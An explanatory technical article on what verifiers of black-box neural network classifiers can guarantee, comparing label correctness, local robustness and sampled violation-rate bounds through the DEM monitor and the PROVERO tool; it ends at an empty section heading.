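# Verifying the labels of a black-box neural network classifier: what can and cannot be guaranteed

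## Classifiers, true labels and what a verifier does

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of categories. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit examples that people have labelled. No programmer writes the rules that separate cats from dogs, and the program makes mistakes, including on inputs that any person would find easy. Verifying such a program means trying to show, by proof or by controlled sampling, that it meets a stated requirement. The obvious requirement for a classifier is that it label inputs correctly. This is hard even to state formally, and most published methods establish something else, usually that a small change to the input would not change the label.

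### Scores, labels and true labels

Let K be the number of categories. For an input x, which for an image is the list of its pixel values, a K-class classifier computes K scores, s₁(x), s₂(x) and so on, and returns the label with the highest one:

f(x) = argmaxₖ sₖ(x)

If two labels tie for the highest score, Bollig (2026) chooses the lower-numbered one in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. In the simplest networks, a chain of layers computes the scores. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function to each result. A very common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Many classifiers end with softmax, which rescales the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The rescaled scores look like probabilities, but softmax doesn't ensure that labels with a score of 0.9 are right nine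 times in ten.

Besides the classifier f, there is a function t that gives each input its true label, the one it ought to have. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) describes t as a model of human perception, which the network approximates from a finite number of labelled examples. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls t a labelling oracle and adds a value for inputs that should have no label, such as a picture of static among handwritten digits. A K-class classifier cannot return that value, so any label it gives those inputs is wrong.

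One can find t at a single point by asking people. Tramèr and colleagues showed each image to several people and accepted a new label when more than 70% of them agreed on it. This costs money and takes time, and it gives t only at the points people were asked about. People also make mistakes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines an error of the network as a disagreement with a "human decision oracle" and does not account for the oracle's own mistakes. Such mistakes occur in standard data. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) prints an image from MNIST, the usual collection of handwritten digits, as a sign that the data can be imperfect. The image's official label is 7, but the paper's method assigns it to the digit 1.

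### The general form of a verifier

A verifier is a procedure V that takes a classifier and an input, or a set of inputs, and returns one of three verdicts:

V(f, x) ∈ {accept, reject, unknown}

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of methods that certify robustness, write their verifier as A(f, x₀, y₀, ε), where ε is the size of the input change the verifier must consider and y₀ is the true label of x₀. A benchmark supplies y₀, and the verifier checks whether the network keeps to that label near x₀. When the classifier is in use, nobody has y₀, and the only available substitute is f(x₀), the label in doubt.

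Verifiers can return "unknown" because many questions about networks take too long to settle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the annual competition for verification tools. A tool gets 10 points for correctly showing that a property holds or fails, no points for a timeout or an "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong result. The organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, they request a counterexample from the tool that reports a violation. Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, while no single run can confirm that a property holds everywhere.

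Under black-box access, a verifier may submit inputs and see the resulting labels or scores, but not the network's weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes). Under white-box access, it may read the architecture and every weight. Sources define these terms slightly differently. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) counts both labels and confidence scores among the outputs an attacker with query access may receive, and includes the training data in white-box knowledge. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), which is about auditors, also defines black-box access by queries and outputs, but lists sampling probabilities among the inner workings that make access "grey-box". A verifier needs scores to tell a label that won by 0.51 to 0.49 from one that won by 0.98 to 0.02.

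Being able to read the weights also doesn't guarantee understanding them. Bollig describes two small networks with the same structure. In one, the weights are all 0, 1 or −1, and a line of algebra shows that the network returns the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It appears to approximate the same function, but Bollig remarks that exactly what it computes is less clear. White-box methods get their strength from calculating with the weights, as in exact verification, and don't require anyone to understand what the weights mean.

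A verifier may also have side information besides queries or weights. The most familiar kind is labelled examples, which are inputs for which t is known, so the verifier can count how often f agrees with it. Another kind is a bound on smoothness. Suppose that no score can change by more than L times the distance the input moves (L is called a Lipschitz constant), and that the top score exceeds the next by m. If the input moves a distance r, the top score falls by at most Lr and any other score rises by at most Lr, so the label cannot change as long as r is less than m/(2L). For example, if m is 0.6 and L is 3, no move smaller than 0.1 can change the label. The bound has to come from the weights or from the way the network was built, because the scores may change steeply between any two points the verifier queried.

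The remaining kind of side information is a formal specification. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual form, a pair of conditions (Φ, Ψ), with Φ on the input and Ψ on the output. The verifier must decide whether every input that satisfies Φ leads to an output that satisfies Ψ. For a dog classifier, Φ would be "x is a picture of a dog" and Ψ would be "the score for dog is the highest". Ψ is a simple comparison of numbers, but nobody knows how to write Φ formally.

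### Three properties a verifier can check

A classifier f is correct at x if f(x) = t(x). It is locally robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the perturbation region, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of x. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) frames the verification problem as checking local robustness in a small neighbourhood of a fixed input. An adversarial example is an input in the region that someone has deliberately changed, and that looks the same to a person but receives a wrong label. Distance can be measured in several ways. The most common measure, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel.

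The third property is a limit on the violation rate, which is the probability that an input drawn at random from a distribution D breaks a condition φ. The property holds if this rate is at most a threshold θ. Its meaning depends on the choice of φ and D. If φ is "the label is right" and D is the distribution of inputs that the classifier will meet in use, the violation rate is the ordinary error rate, which Huang and colleagues call risk in their 2016 paper. If φ is "the label is the same as at x" and D is uniform over the perturbation region, the limit is a weaker form of local robustness that doesn't involve the true label.

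A hypothetical, deliberately useless classifier shows how different these properties are. It gives "cat" a score of 1 and every other label a score of 0, whatever the input, and it labels 1,000 photographs, 400 of which show cats.

| Property | Condition | The classifier that always returns "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | f(x) = t(x) | Fails on 600 of the 1,000 photographs |
| Local robustness | f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ within ε of x | Holds at every x, for every ε |
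| Violation rate at most θ | A random input breaks φ with probability at most θ | Rate 0 if φ is "the label stays the same"; 0.6 on these photographs if φ is "the label is right" |

Only a constant classifier can be locally robust at every possible input for a fixed ε above zero. Any two images can be connected by a chain of intermediate images, each within ε of the last. If the classifier is robust at every image in the chain, the label cannot change at any step, so the two images must have the same label. This is why, as *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) observes, robustness makes no sense as a requirement on a classifier's entire input domain. A useful classifier has to change its label somewhere, so the requirement is reasonable only near chosen inputs, within a radius small enough that the true label does not change either.

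Tramèr and colleagues showed that a robustness proof can guarantee the wrong label when the radius is too large. They studied an MNIST classifier that, for 87% of test images, provably assigned the test image's correct label to every image within an L∞ distance of 0.4. They then searched within that distance for images that people would read as a different digit. The network agreed with people on 60% of the images found by automated search and 12% of those altered by hand. The proofs were valid, but the regions they covered included images of other digits. Because these images were chosen to make the network disagree with people, the 12% figure doesn't estimate accuracy in ordinary use. A radius of 0.4 is also large when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changes made by hand altered how people read the image in 88% of attempts at 0.4, compared with 26% at 0.3.

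### Soundness, coverage and the strength of a verdict

A verifier is sound if it never accepts when the property fails, and complete if it always accepts when the property holds. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) explains that soundness excludes missed violations and completeness excludes false alarms. Either is trivial to achieve alone, soundness by never accepting and completeness by always accepting. Achieving both takes a lot of computation, and Meng and colleagues describe a three-way choice in which designers give up soundness, completeness or a reasonable running time; recent tools mostly give up completeness. Even a tool that is complete in principle may return "unknown" in practice. PyRAT, an entrant in the 2025 competition, always reaches a yes or a no on ReLU networks "given enough time", but the competition's time limits may stop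 it first.

"Sound" and "complete" are both relative to the property that the verifier checks. A verifier that is sound and complete for local robustness will accept all 1,000 labels of the "always cat" classifier, including 600 that are wrong. Each acceptance of a wrong label is a false accept. The term "false positive" would be ambiguous here, because surveys use it in opposite senses. Li and colleagues use it for a certificate issued to a non-robust input, while Meng and colleagues use it for a needless alarm. Any count of false accepts has to be accompanied by coverage, the share of inputs on which the verifier accepts the classifier's label, since a verifier can avoid every false accept by accepting nothing. A verifier that accepts 50 labels in 1,000 without a mistake may well be less useful than one that accepts 950 with two mistakes.

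A verdict backed by a proof holds for every input in the proof's region, including untested ones. But the proof is about a mathematical description of the network, and the computer that runs the network rounds numbers. Meng and colleagues warn that a verifier that ignores rounding can miss violations, and they found only a few papers that accounted for it.

A statistical bound comes with a stated probability of error. Suppose a verifier draws 700 inputs at random from a perturbation region and the label never changes. If 1% or more of the region had a different label, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99 to the power 700, which is below one in a thousand. The verifier can therefore report a violation rate under 1%, because it would make that report wrongly less than once in a thousand times if the true rate were 1% or higher. No finite number of random draws would be enough for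 it to report that there are no violations. Li and colleagues include probabilistic verifiers of full robustness in their survey, but these need a further argument to get from the samples to every point in the region. In their definition, the chance of error comes from the verifier's own random draws, so it holds for each input, even one chosen by an adversary.

A measured success rate is weaker still. It comes from running the verifier on a set of test cases and counting how often its verdict was right. Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, report such rates for a method that accepts a label when enough randomly chosen nearby inputs share it. Even a high, honestly obtained rate applies only to cases like those in the test. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), argue that a test that finds n failures shows only that there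 are at least n, while security requires assurance that the number stays below some limit. They add that statistical learning theory does give upper bounds on the error rate for inputs from the same source as the training data, but that these bounds are often too conservative for engineers to use.

### The specification problem

None of these guarantees can concern the true label unless the property or the data includes it. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that image classification tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense", because the ideal is agreement with the labels that a person would assign. They therefore assume that each input x is surrounded by a region in which every point has the same true class, though they concede that such a region is "difficult, if not impossible, to define precisely". They call the network safe at x if its label does not change within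 the region. The tool does not check this assumption, which is where human judgement enters. If the region does lie within one true class, a proof of safety shows that f is right throughout the region when f(x) is right, and wrong throughout it when f(x) is wrong.

Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that the verification systems of the time established only that the label was constant in some neighbourhood of some point. Nobody can list all the points around which it ought to be constant, since that would require foreseeing every natural input. The neighbourhoods are also "somewhat arbitrary", small balls chosen because people agree that nothing inside them changes class. The true region of one class is presumably larger and less regular in shape. Verification would first require a definition of the set of legal inputs, those that the classifier ought to get right. Lacking that definition is in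 effect the same as lacking a formal definition of the labels, because specifying which inputs should be labelled "dog" defines "dog".

Verification tools have improved a great deal since then, but the obstacle remains. Bollig's lecture notes of 2026 restate it and add that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog and when a cat, we would probably not need the network. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) finds that research on formal verification still concentrates on a narrow class of properties, mainly local robustness, and that the standard specification language allows only linear arithmetic constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Such constraints can express the requirement that the output of Bollig's second small network be within 0.1 of the larger input, and the inputs 4 and 93 show that the network violates it, since the output is off by 0.21. No comparable constraint on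 pixel values specifies which pictures show a dog.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of distance is no easier way to close the gap, because constructing a distance aligned with the true labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. A distance is aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, one could classify any input perfectly by finding the nearest example.

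In practice, researchers use labelled data in place of the missing definition and verify the neighbourhoods of images whose labels they know. Geng and colleagues found that on MNIST, neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images. A new image of a digit is typically further from its nearest training image than the closest adversarial example is, so any region small enough to verify is too small to contain the new image.

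Others use a second network in place of the definition. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a network g to recognise stop signs, so that a rule such as "where g detects a stop sign, the driving network must brake" can be written as a formula that a verifier can check. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a model trained on both images and text to express properties in ordinary words. Either way, the verifier checks agreement with another fallible network. The 2022 paper proposes training g on different data to avoid systematic errors, but an input that misleads both networks in the same way will still pass.

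Geng and colleagues' own remedy requires white-box access. They look for a pattern of active and inactive neurons that most training images of a digit share, then try to prove that the network gives that digit's label to every input with the pattern. Such patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, compared with none before, but they don't match the true classes exactly. The loosest pattern for the digit 0 fits 967 of the 980 test images of a 0 and also 20 images of other digits. A stricter pattern fits 775 of the 980 and one image of another digit. A proof that every input with the stricter pattern receives the label 0 would therefore also prove that the network mislabels that one image.

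## DEM: judging one label by sampling nearby inputs

DEM (DNN Enable Monitor, where DNN means deep neural network) verifies single labels. Katz and colleagues presented it at an avionics conference in September 2024 as a step towards using neural networks in aircraft. Aircraft engineers have to show that each system fails no more often than a safety analysis permits, and few methods are both precise and fast enough to show this for a large network. DEM therefore checks each output as it appears instead of certifying the whole network. If DEM accepts a label, the rest of the system can use it. Otherwise, a human expert examines the input. A well-trained network is right most of the time, so the expert should have few inputs to examine.

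DEM targets one kind of error, the adversarial example. Katz and colleagues assume that when the label of an input x is correct, most inputs near x share it, whereas an adversarial example is a "glitch" surrounded by inputs with other labels. If so, labelling inputs near x will show whether x is an adversarial example.

### From queries to a verdict

DEM judges an input x in four steps:

1. Submit x to the classifier and record its label, c = f(x).
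2. Draw k inputs at random from the perturbation region of radius ε around x, with every point equally likely.
3. Submit each of these neighbours and count the hits, h, which are the neighbours that also receive the label c.
4. Accept the label if h is greater than a threshold T, and flag the input if it is not.

Both ε and T depend on c because networks are much more stable on some classes than on others, so an input labelled "dog" gets a different radius and threshold from one labelled "cat". Katz and colleagues set k to 1,000, so each verdict takes 1,001 queries. DEM needs only a label from each query, so it can be used even when the classifier's scores are unavailable.

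These steps produce only a count of hits, although Katz and colleagues describe DEM as calculating the probability that a label is wrong. If 950 of the 1,000 neighbours are hits, then roughly 95% of the region has the same label as x. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of this estimate is at most 1.6 percentage points, and Katz and colleagues found that drawing more neighbours hardly changed the results. It is harder to infer from the 95% how likely x's label is to be correct. That depends on how stable correct and incorrect labels usually are, which DEM has to learn from examples.

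### Fitting the radius and the threshold

For each class, calibration starts from genuine inputs, meaning inputs that the network labels correctly. Katz and colleagues then make adversarial examples from them with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. PGD uses the network's weights to calculate this direction, so their calibration needed white-box access, although the finished monitor needs only queries. Someone who can only query the network would have to produce the adversarial examples another way.

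The recall-oriented calibration tries every combination of 150 radii, from 0.001 to 0.15, and every threshold from 0 to 1,000. For each pair it computes two recall rates. The genuine recall, r_g, is the share of genuine inputs with more than T hits, and the adversarial recall, r_a, is the share of adversarial inputs with fewer than T. It keeps the pair with the highest value of

score = w · r_g + (1 − w) · r_a

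Katz and colleagues set w to 0.3, so that missing an adversarial example counts more than flagging a genuine input. Testing all the radii takes 150,000 queries per calibration image. On a laptop with a graphics processor, preparation and calibration took less than four hours per class.

Some inputs have a middling number of hits and could be of either kind. The precision-oriented calibration therefore sets two thresholds. DEM accepts a label above the upper one, marks the input as adversarial below the lower one, and returns "unknown" in between, so the expert needs to look only at the unknowns. The user states how precise the two definite verdicts must be. For acceptances, the algorithm computes precision as

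p_g = r_g / (r_g + (1 − r_a))

where 1 − r_a is the share of adversarial inputs that DEM accepts. The formula gives both shares equal weight, which amounts to assuming that half of all inputs are adversarial. Among the radii that meet the user's minimum, the algorithm picks the one with the best weighted recall. A strict minimum pushes the thresholds apart and produces more unknowns.

### Results on CIFAR-10

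Katz and colleagues tested DEM on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used two networks of well-known designs, a ResNet that labelled 88.35% of the test images correctly and a VGG that labelled 83.75% correctly. For each network, they removed the images it had mislabelled, calibrated DEM on 80% of the rest and evaluated it on the remaining 20%. The only attack they used, PGD, could change each pixel by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1.

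For comparison they ran LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), a 2018 detector that reads the network's activations and trains a regression model to recognise adversarial examples. These are the recall-oriented results for the ResNet:

| Label | Genuine inputs accepted, DEM | Genuine inputs accepted, LID | Adversarial inputs caught, DEM | Adversarial inputs caught, LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63% | 81% | 92% | 54% |
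| Automobile | 65% | 80% | 94% | 43% |
| Bird | 79% | 80% | 91% | 44% |
| Cat | 51% | 74% | 91% | 52% |
| Deer | 80% | 76% | 93% | 47% |
| Dog | 56% | 74% | 91% | 44% |
| Frog | 99% | 76% | 99% | 54% |
| Horse | 65% | 84% | 88% | 44% |
| Ship | 88% | 79% | 96% | 57% |
| Truck | 86% | 83% | 95% | 45% |

On the VGG, DEM accepted between 50% (cat) and 91% (frog and ship) of genuine inputs and caught between 86% and 97% of adversarial ones. Over both networks, it caught more adversarial inputs than LID in all 20 comparisons, while LID accepted more genuine inputs in 15 of them. Part of this difference comes from the choice of w, which favours catching attacks. But DEM also had a higher plain average of the two rates in all 20 comparisons, so against this attack, counting labels worked better than LID, an older method with access to the network's activations.

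The precision-oriented results are harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues set minimum precisions of 85% for acceptances and 80% for adversarial verdicts, and DEM reached these levels in 27 of 40 cases. For cats on the ResNet, it accepted 41% of genuine inputs with a precision of 91%. By the formula above, it therefore accepted about 4% of adversarial inputs, compared with 9% under the other calibration. For frogs, it accepted every genuine input, but its precision of 88% implies that it also accepted about 14% of adversarial inputs, compared with 1% under the other calibration. The 85% minimum allows this, so anyone who chose this calibration to avoid false accepts would have to set a much higher minimum.

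### Stability and ordinary errors

Katz and colleagues began by removing the networks' ordinary errors, about 1,165 of the 10,000 test images for the ResNet and 1,625 for the VGG. The number of cat images left for evaluation implies that the ResNet had mislabelled about a quarter of the cats. In use, DEM would have to judge such images too, and the experiment does not show how many of their labels it would accept. The results cover one attack at one strength, with thresholds fitted to that attack.

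Some evidence suggests that ordinary errors are less stable than correct labels. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) estimated the smallest change to an image, in L∞ distance, that alters a ResNet's label. The median was 0.00089 for correctly labelled images and 0.00017 for mislabelled ones. But *RAT* used gradients to find the nearest change of label, and DEM's random neighbours need not lie in that direction. The figure for correct labels also shows that acceptance by DEM implies little about local robustness. For half of these images, a change smaller than the smallest radius DEM tried could alter the label, and a random sample can easily miss every such change.

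Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, ran a test that needs no gradients. They made six mild changes to each image, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation, and counted how many left the label unchanged. They used AUROC to measure how well this label stability separated correct labels from ordinary errors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four networks and four datasets, label stability reached an AUROC of 0.700, while the highest softmax score, which requires only one query, reached 0.876. Among labels with a softmax score of at least 0.9, the AUROC of label stability fell to 0.508.

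Their explanation starts from the margin m, the gap between the top score and the next, here taken before softmax. As with the Lipschitz bound, a label can change only if the scores move far enough to close this gap. With movement measured as the square root of the scores' summed squared changes, the condition is

m ≤ √2 × (movement of the scores)

The original query already gives the margin m, so stability can add information only if, among images with the same margin, the scores of mislabelled images move further than those of correctly labelled ones. Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and found that, within groups, movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, close to guessing. So on unaltered images, stability adds little information beyond the margin. DEM samples many more neighbours from much wider regions and might do better on ordinary errors, but nobody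 has measured this. If the classifier returns only labels, a verifier can't see the margin, and an AUROC of 0.700 is a real gain over guessing.

Attacked images gave a different result, which fits DEM's success. When PGD could change each pixel by 2/255, or about 0.008, label stability separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 0.76. The softmax score had an AUROC of only 0.37, because the attack makes the network confident in the wrong label. But Kalita and Singh also computed a consistency score from random noise alone, the change most like DEM's sampling. Its AUROC was 0.58 at this attack strength, 0.22 when the attack was twice as strong and 0.06 when it was four times as strong. A value below 0.5 means that attacked images usually looked more stable than clean ones. Presumably the stronger attacks move an image so far into the wrong class that a little noise doesn't bring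 it back. This tests DEM only indirectly, since the noise was weak and they drew it only once per image. But all three attacks were stronger than the one Katz and colleagues used.

Wrong labels can also be stable without any attack. On a set of retinal scans, one of Kalita and Singh's networks was right about only 62.9% of images, yet on average its labels stayed the same under 91.3% of the changes. The rotation had no effect on these scans, so only five of the six changes could alter a label. Even if only wrong labels had been altered, they would still have stayed the same under about 72% of those five changes. The network made these errors partly because some diseases were much rarer in training than in testing. It recognised only 12% of scans showing drusen (deposits under the retina), and its wrong labels for these scans were as stable as any others, so a verifier that counts hits cannot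 detect such errors.

The thresholds may also fail against an attacker who knows about them. Kalita and Singh note that detectors that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows how the detector works.

### Rare attacks and the aviation target

Even if DEM's measured rates held exactly in use, their practical meaning would depend on how common adversarial inputs are. Suppose that the ResNet labels 100,000 inputs "cat", and that 100 of them are adversarial and the rest genuine. At the rates in the table above, DEM would sort them as follows:

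| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 adversarial inputs | 9 | 91 |
| 99,900 genuine inputs | 50,949 | 48,951 |

The expert would have to examine about 49,000 inputs to find 91 attacks, or one in every 540. Among the labels that DEM accepted, about one in 5,700 would be wrong, down from one in 1,000 before. The precision-oriented calibration has the same problem. Its adversarial verdicts on cats had a measured precision of 77% with equal numbers of adversarial and genuine inputs, but with one attack per thousand inputs, only about 0.3% of those verdicts would be right.

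Katz and colleagues cite an aviation target of at most one failure per billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for the most serious kind. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators wanted fewer than one accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million hours, and they assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause one. They therefore allowed each condition a hundredth of that rate.

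The target is a rate per hour and DEM's error rate is per input, so the comparison depends on how many inputs the system handles. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, the cat rates give nine false accepts in 100,000 inputs. At one input an hour, that is 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 90,000 times the target. At one input a second, DEM would accept an adversarial input about every three hours. Even for frogs, the best class, the rate at one input an hour would be 10,000 times the target. For the cat rates to meet the target at one input an hour, fewer than one input in 90 million could be adversarial. A false accept need not cause an accident, because the crew or another system may catch the mistake, but then the safety case rests mainly on them.

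Katz and colleagues write in their introduction that success rates in some classes are high enough for aerospace regulators, but in their results section they write that the results as a whole do not meet certification standards. The second statement is safer. Even the frog result could not have supported the first, because it is based on only 452 adversarial images. If DEM had caught all of them, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 0.66% at 95% confidence.

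The ResNet also makes errors without any attack. If the inputs resembled the CIFAR-10 test images, it would mislabel about 11,650 of every 100,000. Even if DEM detected these errors as reliably as it detects adversarial cats, which is an optimistic guess, it would accept about 1,050 of the wrong labels.

Regulators have not yet decided what they will require of neural networks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote its current guidance on safety analysis, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), for aircraft systems in general, and following it is voluntary. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had not finalised them by September 2026. An industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is also unfinished. The web page of the responsible working group,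 EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

### Later methods that judge single outputs

Katz and Levy, who co-wrote the DEM paper, have since worked on language models used as classifiers, for example to decide whether a review is positive or negative. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) replaces words in a sentence with words of similar meaning to produce up to 1,000 variants, then uses the model's scores on them to estimate how likely the label is to stay the same after such a change. It does this with RoMA, an earlier tool from the same group, which is also the basis of a certification proposal in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). The estimate measures only the label's stability, so a sarcastic review that the model misreads in every variant would still get an excellent score.

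*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) does measure correctness, for a language model that runs on the user's own device and writes free-form answers. The method asks the model the same question five times and withholds the answer if the replies disagree. Accuracy on the questions it still answered nearly doubled. This is a much better result for consistency than Kalita and Singh obtained with image classifiers. One reason may be that a free-form answer can be wrong in many ways, so wrong answers seldom agree by chance, whereas a classifier with ten labels has far fewer possible answers.

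*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that needs no extra queries. It stores the inputs that a classifier has already received. When a new input closely resembles an old one but gets a different label, Clemont raises an alarm and shows a person the conflicting cases. It ran on networks with more than 350 million parameters, which are far too large for exact verification, and took at most a few seconds per decision. An alarm proves that the classifier treated two similar inputs differently, but not which label is wrong. Clemont raises no alarm if nothing similar has come up before, or if the classifier made the same mistake both times.

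None of these three methods gives a probability of error for its verdict on a single input. *ProCerDCL* (2026) does so for a narrower question, whether a network still behaves the same after a compiler has optimised it to run faster. For one input and a chosen distribution of changes to it, the method bounds the probability of a violation. In one test it certified 199 of 200 inputs. A certificate permits rare violations and does not imply robustness in the worst case. When the permitted violation rate is near one in 10,000, comparing the two versions of a network already takes millions of runs.

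## PROVERO: bounding how often nearby inputs change the label

DEM accepts a label when enough of 1,000 random neighbours share it, with thresholds fitted to past attacks. Such a count can also support a mathematical guarantee about the neighbours, though not about whether the label is right. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presented PROVERO, a tool that decides whether the proportion of inputs violating a property is low enough and limits the probability of deciding wrongly. It needs only queries to the classifier and a way to draw independent random inputs.

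The user supplies the distribution D and the condition φ that define the violation rate p. For local robustness, p is usually the share of the perturbation region where the label differs from x's. PROVERO needs no scores. It also works on networks that add random noise to their calculations, as some defences against adversarial examples do, because it assumes only that the trials are independent.

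### Threshold, tolerance and error probability

The user sets three numbers. The threshold θ is the highest violation rate the user wants to allow, η is a tolerance above it, and δ is the largest acceptable probability of a wrong verdict. PROVERO then guarantees that:

- if p ≤ θ, it accepts with probability at least 1 − δ;
- if p > θ + η, it rejects with probability at least 1 − δ.

If p lies between θ and θ + η, either verdict is allowed. Without this gap, no fixed number of draws would be enough, because the verifier would have to separate rates that may be arbitrarily close together. Suppose that θ is 1% and that the verifier had to accept a rate of exactly 1% but reject a rate of 1.0001%. In 10,000 draws, the first rate produces 100 violations on average and the second produces 100.01, while chance typically moves the count by about 10. For a given θ, halving a small gap roughly quadruples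 the number of draws needed.

The guarantee makes acceptance unlikely only when p exceeds θ + η, so an acceptance supports the claim that p is at most θ + η, not that it is at most θ. In one setting that Baluta and colleagues used, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so the supported bound was eleven times θ. The parameter δ limits how often PROVERO would accept over many runs on a region where p exceeds θ + η, which is different from the probability that a particular acceptance is wrong.

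### How many samples a bound takes

The earlier example of 700 draws without a change of label follows a general rule. If the violation rate were above θ, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent draws would be less than (1 − θ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−θn). This is no more than δ when

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / θ

Another approach is to estimate p, whatever it may be. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. It implies that the observed share of violations falls short of p by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). This is no more than δ when

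n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2t²)

At 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.605. The two formulas then give:

| Value of θ or t | Samples if no violation appears | Samples for an estimate to within t |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | About 4,600 | About 2.3 million |
| One in a billion | About 4.6 billion | About 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Baluta and colleagues measured an average of 0.003 seconds per query on large image networks. At that speed, 4.6 billion queries would take about 160 days, and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ would take about 220 million years. The second formula requires so many more queries because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for every value of p, including values near one half, where counts fluctuate most. Counts fluctuate much less when violations are very rare, but the inequality gives no tighter bound in that case.

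A network can meet the requirement and still fail the test that uses fewer draws. With θ at one in a thousand and 4,600 draws, a network whose true violation rate is one in 100,000 will show no violations, and so pass, about 95% of the time. A network with a true rate of one in 2,000 also meets the requirement but will pass only about 10% of the time. A user can decide in advance to tolerate one violation, but this raises the number of draws to about 6,600.

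Scores allow a faster search for rare violations. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, start with 10,000 random inputs and use the network's scores to measure how close each one is to a violation. They keep the closest tenth, make small random changes to these to create new inputs, and repeat until violations appear. Each round makes the event being measured ten times rarer, so a rate of one in a billion takes about nine rounds. They checked 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, and 172 had violations. Ten billion plain random draws missed the violations of eight properties. The new method found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property instead of three minutes. However, as Baluta and colleagues point out, the method gives an estimate without an error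 probability that the user can set in advance.

### Testing wide intervals before narrow ones

PROVERO keeps the error probability and tries to save samples when p is far from θ. Its basic test takes two rates, θ₁ and θ₂, and draws

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ′)

samples. It then compares the observed share of violations with a cut-off between the two rates. If p is at most θ₁, the share will fall below the cut-off with probability at least 1 − δ′, and if p is above θ₂, it will exceed the cut-off with at least the same probability. Since N shrinks quickly as the interval widens, PROVERO begins with the widest intervals:

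1. Test the interval from 0 to θ, and accept if the share is below the cut-off.
2. Test the interval from θ + η to 1, and reject if the share is above the cut-off.
3. Halve both intervals, keeping the ends at θ and θ + η fixed, and repeat.
4. Skip any interval no wider than η. When none wider remains, test the interval from θ to θ + η and return the result.

Each extra test adds a chance of error, so PROVERO sets δ′ to δ divided by the largest number of tests it could run. This keeps the total probability of error at or below δ.

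Baluta and colleagues give an example with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Their baseline always draws enough samples to estimate p, which takes more than 55 million. If p is 0.3, PROVERO rejects after 4,246 samples.

PROVERO saves fewer samples when it accepts than when it rejects. In all of the experiments η was at least as large as θ, so PROVERO skipped the interval from 0 to θ and could accept only at the final test. With θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, the median number of samples was 83,121. About 4,200 samples with no violations would have been enough for the same bound of 0.0011. Baluta and colleagues report that PROVERO used 687 times fewer samples than their baseline in this setting, but the baseline relies on a loose inequality. Hoeffding's inequality with a cut-off halfway between θ and θ + η needs only a sixth as many samples as the baseline, which reduces the saving to a factor of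 about 115.

### Experiments and white-box rivals

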